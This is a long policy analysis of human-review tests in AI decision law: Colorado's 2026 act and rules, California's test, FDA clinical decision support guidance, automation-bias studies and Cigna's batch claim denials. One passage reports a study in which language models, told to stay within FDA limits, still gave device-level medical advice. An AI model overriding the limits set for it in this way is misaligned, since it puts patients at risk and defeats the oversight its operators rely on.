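The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, which it defined loosely as a factor that helps to make the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The 2026 act that replaced it requires the output to be a "non-de minimis factor" and to actually affect the outcome, even though "non-de minimis" sounds like a lower bar than "substantial."

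Suppose someone without a driving licence applies for a job as a driver, and the employer's software gives her a low score. A low score can cause a rejection, so the 2024 act would probably have covered hers. The 2026 act probably doesn't, because the employer would have rejected her anyway for lacking a licence. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, accordingly treats the new act's term, "materially influence", as harder to meet than the 2024 test.

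The difference may be smaller in practice because the new definition of an effect is broad. The definition, which the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes in full, includes "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", and anything else that meaningfully alters how someone makes the decision. A regulator could argue that a score affects the outcome whenever a manager takes it into account, even if she would have reached the same decision without it.

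The 2026 act also requires less of the companies it covers. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that it omits the earlier act's risk-management programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. As in the UK after its reform, lighter duties give companies less reason to arrange their decisions so that the law doesn't apply.

### Two meanings of "de minimis"

The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. In August 2026 the department asked for comments on two standards. Both included the presumption described earlier, which applied if the system's output about the individual matched the outcome and the decision-maker had either reviewed that output or seen only data the system had screened.

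The standards differed in what made an output too minor to matter and in how a company could rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When is the output de minimis? | Its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
| What if other factors counted for more? | That alone doesn't make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if they played a significantly larger role |
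| What evidence helps the company? | The decision-maker recorded her own judgment first, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied another documented cut-off | She reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on it |

Suppose an employer gives the software's score 20% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 40% each. A candidate gets 70 on the interview, 70 on the work sample and 40 from the software, for a total of 64. The pass mark is 65. A software score of 45 would have been enough to pass, so the output was decisive. Standard 1 would almost certainly cover this rejection. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview and the work sample each counted for twice as much as the software's score.

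Standard 1's evidence mostly concerns whether the output changed this decision, while evidence for Standard 2, which resembles California's test, mostly concerns the person who made it. A capable manager can review a whole file and still let the score change the decision, so passing Standard 2 doesn't prove that the output had no effect.

The requirement that other information support the outcome doesn't help much either. A CV showing ten years' experience and an unexplained two-year gap could support hiring or rejecting the candidate.

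Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, compared the standards with current uses of the technology and suggested that companies would escape the act more easily under Standard 2. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce backed that standard and welcomed the department's choice of it for the October draft. But the draft kept the condition that the output match the outcome.

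The October draft also let a company cite hard cut-offs it applied consistently. August's Standard 1 had given the example of a minimum grade average, which a college could check without AI. A cut-off on the software's own score is different because the decision still depends on that score, as it does when a lender sets a minimum credit score.

### The rules Colorado adopted

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions for recruiters. Under Rule 6.2, an output is presumed to materially influence a hiring decision if it is "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer (here, the employer) reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

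The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how it decided:

- The person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- She had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Most of this follows Standard 2, and the last item comes from Standard 1. August's version of Standard 2 didn't mention time. Adding it matters because a manager with full authority and 20 years' experience can still reject someone in 10 seconds.

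The rules also include a hiring example in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding, even though she also assessed the candidates herself. She can probably rebut it, but only if she "can provide evidence of the review". She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

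It isn't clear whether the presumption still requires the output to match the outcome. Staney's account mentions only that the output is about a person and that the employer reviewed it, and the hiring example seems to treat seeing the score as enough. A decision inconsistent with the output is also allowed as rebuttal evidence, which suggests that a match is no longer required, since otherwise such a decision wouldn't trigger the presumption at all. But this is weak evidence, because August's Standard 1 had the same redundancy.

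If the condition is gone, the presumption now covers more cases. In the earlier example, where the tool and the reviewer judge independently, it would apply to all 100 cases the reviewer decided after seeing the output, instead of only the 82 in which they agreed.

An employer that can't rebut the presumption must send a rejected candidate a disclosure within 30 days explaining the tool's role. It then has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the candidate asks for human review of the decision, the employer must confirm within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". This is stricter than the standard for the original decision, where the manager may look at the score if she also does her own review. The rules specify when the employer can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

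For some employers, accepting coverage may cost about as much as collecting the evidence to avoid it. Suppose a manager interviews 40 people and hires one. At $45 an hour, five minutes of notes on each candidate costs $150. If the employer accepts coverage, a minute on each of 39 disclosures costs about $29, and two hour-long reviews requested by candidates would bring the total to about $119. The employer might therefore choose to send the disclosures. But the August draft required employers to disclose any score that was among the main reasons for a rejection, so an employer that fears a discrimination claim may prefer to keep notes and disclose nothing.

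### When Colorado can enforce the rules

According to Davis Polk, the act will take effect on 1 January 2027 only if the attorney general completes the rulemaking by then. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. This cure period lasts until 1 January 2030 and doesn't apply to intentional or repeated violations, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

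The cure period weakens the presumption. In the cost model, reversing the burden of proof deterred nominal review because the employer expected to pay a large fine. If an employer can cure a first violation by sending the letters late, the expected fine is close to zero no matter how likely the employer is to lose. An employer that plans a nominal review is probably violating the act intentionally, but the attorney general would have to find evidence of the plan. A company that never examined its review process may therefore be less likely to be fined than one that described the weaknesses of its process in a memo.

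The department also said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this policy doesn't bind future enforcement, gives no examples and leaves companies with nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber had asked for the duties to begin at least 12 months after publication, or for a formal grace period.

A lawsuit may give companies that extra time anyway. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice filed its own complaint. A federal court blocked enforcement of the act on 27 April, according to KPA, a workplace compliance company. KPA thought the replacement act had left the order with no immediate practical effect. But Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October, and Staney wrote in December that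 the pause would last until two weeks after the judge rules. It is not yet known when a company will first have to rebut the presumption.

### One hiring manager in two states

The manager in Colorado's example has 40 candidates. She looks at their work samples, interviews them all and sees a score for each. To show how the two states' tests differ, the table applies both to her decision and to some less careful versions of it.

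| What the manager did | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Did a full review, understood the scores and kept notes | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut |
| Did the same and kept no notes | Not covered | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut |
| Did a full review and kept notes, but didn't know what the scores meant | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer may be able to rebut |
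| Did a full review but had no power to reject the top scorer | Covered | Covered |
| Hired the top scorer and looked at nothing else | Covered | Covered |

The burden of proof matters in the second row. The manager did the same work as in the first row, and California's definition depends on that work. If California's privacy agency disputed her involvement, it would ordinarily have to prove that she wasn't involved, and missing notes would make that harder, whereas in Colorado missing notes hurt the employer.

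In the third row, California is stricter than Colorado, though Colorado usually seems the stricter of the two. California requires a reviewer to understand the output, while Colorado's rebuttal evidence concerns the reviewer's understanding of the subject, such as what makes a good nurse or accountant. A Colorado employer could therefore give an expert a score she doesn't understand and still have a good argument that she made the decision. California's requirement seems useful because someone who doesn't know how often a score is wrong can't easily judge when to ignore it.

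In both states, an employer can decide for itself that its manager's review was good enough and send no letter, so rejected candidates have little reason to suspect that a tool was involved. Colorado's presumption applies only if the attorney general investigates, so a company that expects no investigation can treat the two states' rules as much the same.

### What each kind of evidence rewards

Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate. Employers tracked how fast recruiters worked. If other employers are similar, most will have to create evidence of how recruiters decide from scratch, and they will probably start with whatever is cheapest.

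Evidence of authority and expertise is the easiest to produce. An employer can write one policy stating that managers may overrule the software, and keep one CV for each manager. Those documents will be the same for 10,000 decisions, so they can't show what happened in any one of them. They are still worth requiring, because they rule out reviewers who have to follow the software's output. But an employer that has only these documents may have updated its job descriptions without changing how it makes decisions.

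Review time is harder to fake across many cases than for one. A manager can leave a file open without reading it, so the log for one candidate is weak evidence that she reviewed it. But if she had six hours for reviews on Tuesday and decided 120 cases, she averaged at most three minutes per case. An investigator could check this from calendars, payroll and the number of applications. The rule therefore gives employers a reason to hire more reviewers or have each of them review fewer cases.

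Staney points out that employers bought these tools to get through candidates faster. An employer that gives managers time to read every file loses much of the time saved. It may still benefit from the software if the score helps a careful manager notice something she missed, but a vendor would find that benefit harder to sell.

#### Recording a judgment before seeing the score

August's Standard 1 listed this evidence. The evidence would presumably also help prove that an independent review took place under the adopted rules, and it comes closest to showing what would have happened without the output.

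Suppose the manager writes down a yes or no for each of her 40 candidates, opens the scores, and then changes three answers from yes to no. Her notes are good evidence that the score was decisive in those three cases but not in the other 37. The employer should send disclosures to those three people, and it has learned where the software makes a difference.

The same record gives the employer a reason to discourage managers from changing their minds. If the employer forbids changes, it can rebut the presumption every time, but the scores then serve no purpose. If the three changes were improvements, it also ends up with worse hires. The employer would be more tempted to let managers see the scores first and write their "independent" judgments afterwards. Its software could prevent this by hiding the scores until the manager has saved an answer, and the software's timestamps would be better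 evidence than a note.

#### Hiding the score

Standard 1 also let an employer show that the decision-maker never saw the output. In the adopted rules, the presumption depends on a review by the deployer, which is broader than August's reference to the decision-maker. If a human resources department saw the scores and kept them from the manager, the company would still have reviewed them.

Hiding a score from the manager is a real safeguard if nobody else uses it, but an employer has little reason to pay for an unused score. It could instead use the score earlier in hiring, to choose which candidates the manager meets.

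August's presumption dealt with this by covering outputs that constrain a set of options or screen the data the decision-maker sees. If the final rule keeps that language, an employer gains nothing by hiding the score from a manager whose candidates the software picked.

The problem is harder when an employer uses an outside recruiter. Suppose a staffing agency scores 300 people and sends an employer five names without their scores, and the employer's manager interviews all five. The Colorado Department of Law raised this kind of case in its August notice and asked whether the agency or the employer should be responsible. If only the employer owed the duties, and only for scores it had seen, it could avoid those duties by paying the agency to look at the scores.

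#### Departing from the output

A decision that is inconsistent with the software's output is sensible evidence that a human decided, if it is the decision in dispute. If the software recommended a candidate and the manager rejected her, the recommendation probably didn't cause the rejection. Overrides in other cases would be much weaker evidence if an employer could use them to defend this decision.

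An employer that thought a record of overrides would protect it might ask managers to override the software a few times each month, which could make its decisions worse. Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and is right in 900. A manager who overrules 50 at random will, on average, turn 45 correct answers into errors and fix 5 errors. The number of errors rises from 100 to 140, and the employer can show an override rate of 5%. Overruling only recommendations on candidates near the pass mark, where either answer is defensible, would do less damage, but those overrides would be even weaker evidence of the manager's independence.

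A reviewer who overrules the software because she found mistakes will record reasons that refer to the candidate. Investigators could sample those reasons and check whether the facts they cite were in the file. The override rate alone doesn't distinguish her from a reviewer who was filling a quota.

### Tools that only summarise or organise

A company can also argue that its tool isn't ADMT. If that's correct, it has nothing to rebut. The act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Seyfarth, a law firm, reads this exclusion as not applying to tools that generate a score, ranking or prediction that influences the outcome. On that reading, an employer can't get its scoring software excluded by calling it an "application organiser".

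It could redesign the software, though. Suppose a tool that used to rate a candidate 35 out of 100 now writes, "Limited relevant experience; two unexplained career gaps." The manager sees no number, but she has much the same reason to reject the candidate. Another summary of the same CV might read, "Six years in related roles; left work twice to care for a parent." Both summaries could be accurate, but the choice between them could decide whether she reads any further.

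The August draft partly addressed this with a presumption that covered any "other inference", defined as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. "Limited relevant experience" seems to fit that definition, while a list of jobs and dates doesn't. But the exclusion for summaries is part of the definition of ADMT, so a company would argue that the presumption never applies. The best reply relies on the word "solely" in that exclusion, because a tool that also judges a candidate does more than summarise.

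Organising applications raises a similar question, because sorting 500 of them by date is clearly clerical, but sorting them by "relevance" ranks them, even if the feature has another name.

Summaries are also harder to investigate than scores. A regulator can compare 1,000 scores with their outcomes in an afternoon. To find out whether summaries influenced managers, it would have to read them, decide which were favourable and check what they left out. An employer that wanted to keep it unclear how much it relies on AI would therefore have good reason to choose summaries. Other employers would choose them for a better reason, because a summary with links to the original documents can make a real review quicker.

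Davis Polk also describes an exclusion for systems whose use policy forbids using them for consequential decisions. This makes sense for ordinary chatbots, because a company that offers one to the public can't supervise every conversation. It would be odd to give that company a hiring vendor's duties because one manager asked the chatbot for advice.

Developers have an incentive to write a prohibition and not check too closely whether customers obey it. Suppose a manager pastes five CVs into a chatbot, asks whom to hire and follows the answer. If the exclusion depends only on the policy's wording, her decision could fall outside the act even though she based it entirely on the chatbot's answer. If the exclusion protects only the developer, her employer still owes the candidate a disclosure. The second reading would better serve the act's purpose, because the employer knows what its manager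 did. But it would also make the employer responsible for a tool that may have come with none of the documentation that developers of hiring software must provide.

### What business and consumer groups wanted

The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the October draft's matching condition applied even to independent reviewers and weakened the incentive to pay for them. Crenshaw argued that the condition "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

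If Colorado has removed the matching condition, the presumption now applies to accurate and inaccurate reviewers alike, so accurate reviewers are no worse off. That answers the complaint about accuracy, though the Chamber may not like the answer. Neither seeing a score nor agreeing with it proves that the score caused the decision, so the presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who should produce evidence than as evidence of what caused the decision.

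The adopted rules deal better with the objection about incentives. A company that reviews carefully has a list of evidence that will probably place its decision outside the act, and the hiring example confirms that looking at a score doesn't disqualify it. But the rules reward only companies that can prove their review. A large employer with good software can collect that proof automatically, while a small employer with a conscientious manager but no records gets no benefit from her care.

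The Chamber also wanted Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. The exclusion would cover a harmless check for a required licence. It could also cover a rule that rejects everyone with a predicted performance score below 60, unless the exclusion was limited to criteria that don't depend on a model.

CCIA, the technology trade association, asked for a threshold closer to California's. It got part of what it wanted, since the evidence that exempts a company from Colorado's act is now much like California's definition of human involvement. The remaining difference is mostly about proof. In August, Fisher Phillips (2026) told employers to expect coverage under either standard if a tool ranks or scores people. Staney reports that after the rules were adopted, the firm warned that saying "a human made the final call" isn't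 a rebuttal by itself.

By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and one of its lawyers, Kara Williams, testified at the October hearing. The argument for stronger rules is that deployers can still avoid responsibility in several ways. Requiring enough time for review removes one of them, at least on paper, because a manager who clicks through files in seconds can no longer rely on her job title to show that a human decided.

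Colorado's act has other gaps. Under the standard the state chose, an output can fall outside the act because other factors counted for significantly more, even if the output was decisive for a particular candidate. The employer is also the first to judge whether its own evidence is good enough, and a candidate who gets no disclosure can't see that evidence or sue under the act to obtain it. Requiring companies to report how many decisions they treat as exempt would at least help the attorney general decide which companies to investigate. An employer that scored 10,000 applicants and claimed an independent review of every one would then have to explain how it had time for the reviews.

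## Software that advises doctors

US law on medical software depends more on what the developer meant a doctor to do with a recommendation than on what the doctor does with it, unlike Colorado's rules, which depend on what a manager did with a score. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some "clinical decision support" from the rules on medical devices. Clinical decision support is software that helps doctors choose tests, diagnoses or treatments, and it ranges from drug allergy warnings to ranked lists of cancer drugs. Device makers' duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can include getting clearance or approval before they sell a product, but developers of exempt software have none of these duties.

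### The four conditions

Software has to meet all four of the act's conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes and interprets. In short:

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
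3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The developer intends it to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't "rely primarily" on it when they decide about a patient.

The first two conditions concern the type of data. Software that suggests follow-up for weak bones after reading a radiologist's report can be exempt, but software that reads the scan itself is a device. Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition.

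The fourth condition is the reliance trigger. To interpret "primarily", the FDA looks mostly at what the developer tells the doctor, rather than at the software's share of the decision, which New York City's rule for employers defines with relative weights. The FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose and inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition however good the explanation is, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review it. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device.

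Two of the FDA's examples describe nearly identical products. Each searches a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then ranks approved treatments. The first, for cancer, is exempt from regulation as a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and shows which ones best match the patient. The second, for depression, counts as a device because it withholds the full reports and doesn't show which studies match. A doctor might follow the top suggestion from either product without question.

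### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The FDA published drafts of its guidance in 2017 and 2019 and the final version in September 2022. The final version exempted much less software than the 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Under the 2022 text, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, software failed the third condition if it gave one specific answer, calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease, or supported an urgent decision.

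The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The FDA thought doctors were more likely to accept advice without thinking when the software gave a single answer than when it gave a list.

That rule gave developers a reason to lengthen their lists. Suppose a tool found only one suitable antibiotic for a patient. The tool counted as a device if it showed just that drug, but the developer could add two poor alternatives below it and call the output a "prioritized list", which the FDA accepted. A busy doctor would probably prescribe the first drug either way.

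The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The agency still considers that software fails the third condition if it gives a single specific answer. But the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
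|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One recommended antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Device | FDA won't enforce the rules |
| Risk of future heart problems, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device | FDA won't enforce the rules |
| Risk of heart problems in the next 24 hours, based on the same data | Device | Device |
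| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

The 24-hour version now fails the fourth condition under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The agency hasn't said how far ahead a prediction must look to stop being urgent. One of its examples of software it won't regulate predicts deaths within 90 days of a lung transplant, so the limit for predictions like these seems to lie between a day and three months.

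Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA could have decided that such software meets the third condition. It instead promised only not to enforce the rules, so it can change its mind later. They also note that in the new text the FDA asks for less detailed disclosure. A developer can now summarise its general approach and put the most useful information first, which helps companies that want to keep their methods secret. The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, and Gonzalez and Newberger question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

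### What the developer intends and what the doctor does

Suppose two hospitals buy the exempt cancer tool. Oncologists at one read the studies before they choose a drug, while those at the other always prescribe the first drug on the list. The tool stays exempt at both because the fourth condition depends on how much the developer intends doctors to rely on it. The difference between the two hospitals would matter a great deal under the European test or Colorado's.

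Developers can therefore plan for the exemption much as they can for rules based on the type of system, and a hospital has no reason under this law to hide how much its doctors rely on the tool. But the developer has little reason to find out how much they do, because if its logs showed that doctors accepted 98% of recommendations within five seconds, it would have a harder time arguing that the tool was built for independent review. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

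A developer can't meet the fourth condition just by printing "This tool does not replace clinical judgment" on every screen. In another of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its label states the purpose, the intended users and patients, and the outputs, and the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software is still a device, because the doctor can't see which facts it took from the patient's record, how the developer separated training and test data, or which variables mattered most.

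Wording matters more under the third condition. The FDA's examples of single answers that it will tolerate describe a treatment plan or diagnosis that a professional should "consider", or should review, revise and finalise. A developer can add such phrases to a label without changing the software. They have therefore been more useful to developers since 2026, although they don't help if the tool reads scans or handles emergencies.

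The exemption rewards developers for showing sources and reasons, but few doctors will have time to read everything. If a tool cites five studies and a doctor needs six minutes for each, reading them takes half an hour per patient, or ten hours on a day with 20 patients. She will probably check only the recommendations that surprise her. The disclosure is still useful, because a hospital pharmacist can check the studies once for every doctor, and a warning that the patient's kidney test is missing takes seconds to read.

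### What doctors do with wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine suggests that access to the evidence doesn't protect doctors from bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly:

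| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, the suggestion was decisive in at least 37% of cases for the very experienced radiologists and 60% for the inexperienced ones. All of them could see the mammogram, so they could have judged the case without the suggestion.

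The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. It also didn't test exempt software, which has to show doctors more than a bare suggestion. Software that reads mammograms is regulated as a medical device.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations didn't reliably protect clinicians from deliberately biased models. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI. Users defer more when advice is harder to check. That supports the FDA's demand for usable sources rather than a persuasive paragraph, though none of these experiments tests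 the full set of disclosures the FDA recommends.

Language models easily produce persuasive paragraphs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, gave doctors AI support during spoken conversations, while they were still questioning simulated patients. It also reported a sign of over-reliance.

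*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports contrary evidence from a trial with real patients. The trial compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result is reassuring about routine use, but notes that look alike on average can't show what a doctor would do if the chatbot made a serious mistake.

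Doctors can also rely on good advice too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors used a language model. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the other doctors, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. A later trial found a modest improvement when doctors had a model's help, according to the copilot study.

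Independent judgment can therefore lead to more wrong diagnoses when the software is more accurate than the doctor. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who reviews every recommendation catches 4 of the 10 errors but wrongly overrules 8 correct answers, so 86 patients get the right diagnosis, four fewer than if she had followed the tool every time. The fourth condition encourages this kind of review.

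### When a language model doesn't stay within the limits

The FDA can compare a conventional program with its label because the program keeps doing the same thing, such as listing treatments. This is harder with a language model, whose output depends on what the doctor asks. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's limits for exempt software. Both still readily gave the kind of advice that only a device may give, across a range of medical scenarios.

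The test took place while the 2022 guidance applied, and the FDA might now tolerate some single answers that it counted as device output at the time. Advice in an emergency would still count as device output. The result is a problem for any rule based on intent, because a developer can sincerely intend its model to provide options for a doctor to review and still sell one that produces instructions.

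MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate such devices, in a discussion paper that changes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed scale of how independently software acts, from giving information that doesn't direct anyone to acting fully autonomously. A second scale measures how much harm a wrong output could do. If the FDA used both, a tool that advised on chemotherapy could face stricter requirements than one that advised on hay fever, even if the developer intended doctors to rely on the two equally.

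### Would stricter rules keep useful tools from patients?

Critics of the 2022 guidance thought the FDA had gone beyond the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that the third condition requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and that software giving a single recommendation or a risk score meets it. That seems right as a reading of the text, since Congress put the limit on reliance in the fourth condition and set no minimum number of options in the third.

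The practical objection to the extra rules is that they keep good software from doctors and patients. The lawyer Brad Thompson argued that the guidance effectively handcuffed developers and doctors, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument about generative AI in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warning that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

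These are mostly predictions. To measure the loss, someone would have to count the tools that developers dropped or delayed because of the guidance, then estimate how patients would have fared with them. The trial in which the model outscored the doctors suggests the loss could be large, but it used written cases and didn't test whether regulation had kept any tools off the market.

The absence of regulated generative AI devices also has more than one possible explanation. Clearance may cost developers too much, or they may prefer to sell products they consider exempt.

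Sepsis software shows that a rule that is strict on paper doesn't necessarily keep a tool out of hospitals. MedTech Dive reported around the time of the 2022 guidance that hospitals were using sepsis prediction tools that the FDA hadn't cleared. One came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, and researchers at Michigan Medicine found that it performed worse than advertised. Some people in the industry had assumed that predicting sepsis was different from diagnosing it, and so wasn't the FDA's concern. In this case patients had access to the tool but lacked an independent check that it worked.

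Hospitals also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues against both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Such a framework could take into account that a hospital can watch how its own doctors use a model, which an outside developer often can't.

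### How malpractice law affects reliance

A doctor's incentives come largely from malpractice law, whatever the software's developer intended. In the US, an injured patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and caused the injury. That standard depends heavily on what other competent doctors do, so it can discourage a doctor from following unusual advice from software, even when the advice is good.

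Suppose the usual treatment harms 10 in 100 patients and software recommends an unusual one that harms 8 in 100. An injured patient wins a claim 2% of the time if the doctor followed usual practice and 20% of the time if she didn't, and the average award is $500,000. All these figures are imaginary.

| What the doctor does | Expected award per patient, software still unusual | Expected award per patient, following software is usual practice |
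|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Follows the software | $8,000 | $800 |

At first the doctor has a reason to ignore the better treatment. Once most doctors follow the software, she has a reason to follow it even when she shouldn't, so malpractice law would encourage automation bias. For example, if she knows something about a patient that raises the recommended treatment's risk to 15 in 100, following the software still costs her $1,500 in expected awards, compared with $10,000 for ignoring it.

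If the doctor records why the recommendation didn't suit the patient, a court may well find that her decision met the standard, which would lower the 20%. But the note would hurt her if the recommendation turned out to be right and her reasons were poor. Insurance pays most awards, so the money matters less to her than the table suggests, although a lawsuit still takes up her time and hurts her reputation.

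The fourth condition may add to the doctor's legal risk. A developer that shows its sources can argue that she had all the information she needed to spot the mistake, even if she had only six minutes with the patient. Crootof and colleagues' concern about reviewers who take the blame for a system's design applies here, because the disclosures that keep the developer outside the device rules may also help it in court.

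Doctors' organisations are trying to shift that responsibility to developers. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how safely these devices perform, since the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. In October, the American Medical Association published its own framework for dividing responsibility, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). Both have an obvious interest in the outcome. But the exemption gives developers little reason to test whether doctors catch errors, and having to pay for the errors that doctors predictably miss would give them one.

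## Insurers' reviews of medical claims

Doctors also work for health insurers, where they decide whether the insurer should pay for care that another doctor ordered. An insurer can refuse to pay for care that it decides isn't "medically necessary" for that patient. It may decide this before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or after the patient has gone home.

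Many states require a company doctor, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Insurers in these states therefore need a human reviewer to deny such a claim lawfully, whereas an employer can choose to add one to escape a law on automated decisions. An insurer can appear to comply cheaply by having the doctor review claims in name only.

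### Cigna's batches

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to review medical claims. A claim has one code for the patient's diagnosis and another for the test or treatment. Cigna kept a list of the procedures it accepted for each illness. If the codes didn't match the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a medical director signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

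PxDx compared codes with a list that people had written and learned nothing from data, so a law limited to machine learning would not cover it. Cigna (2025) denies in court that PxDx is even an "algorithm".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The same system could both speed up approvals and let doctors deny claims unread, so Cigna's description of its purpose doesn't show whether doctors read the claims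 they denied. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screens the claim before a medical director reviews it. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list of procedures whose claims could be denied without anyone reading the files. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If the ordinary review had cost $200 per claim, denying those claims would have lost Cigna over $1 million a year, so the saving seems to have depended on skipping that review.

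### What review times can prove

The 1.2 seconds per claim is an average, so a doctor may have spent a minute on one claim in a batch and ignored the rest.

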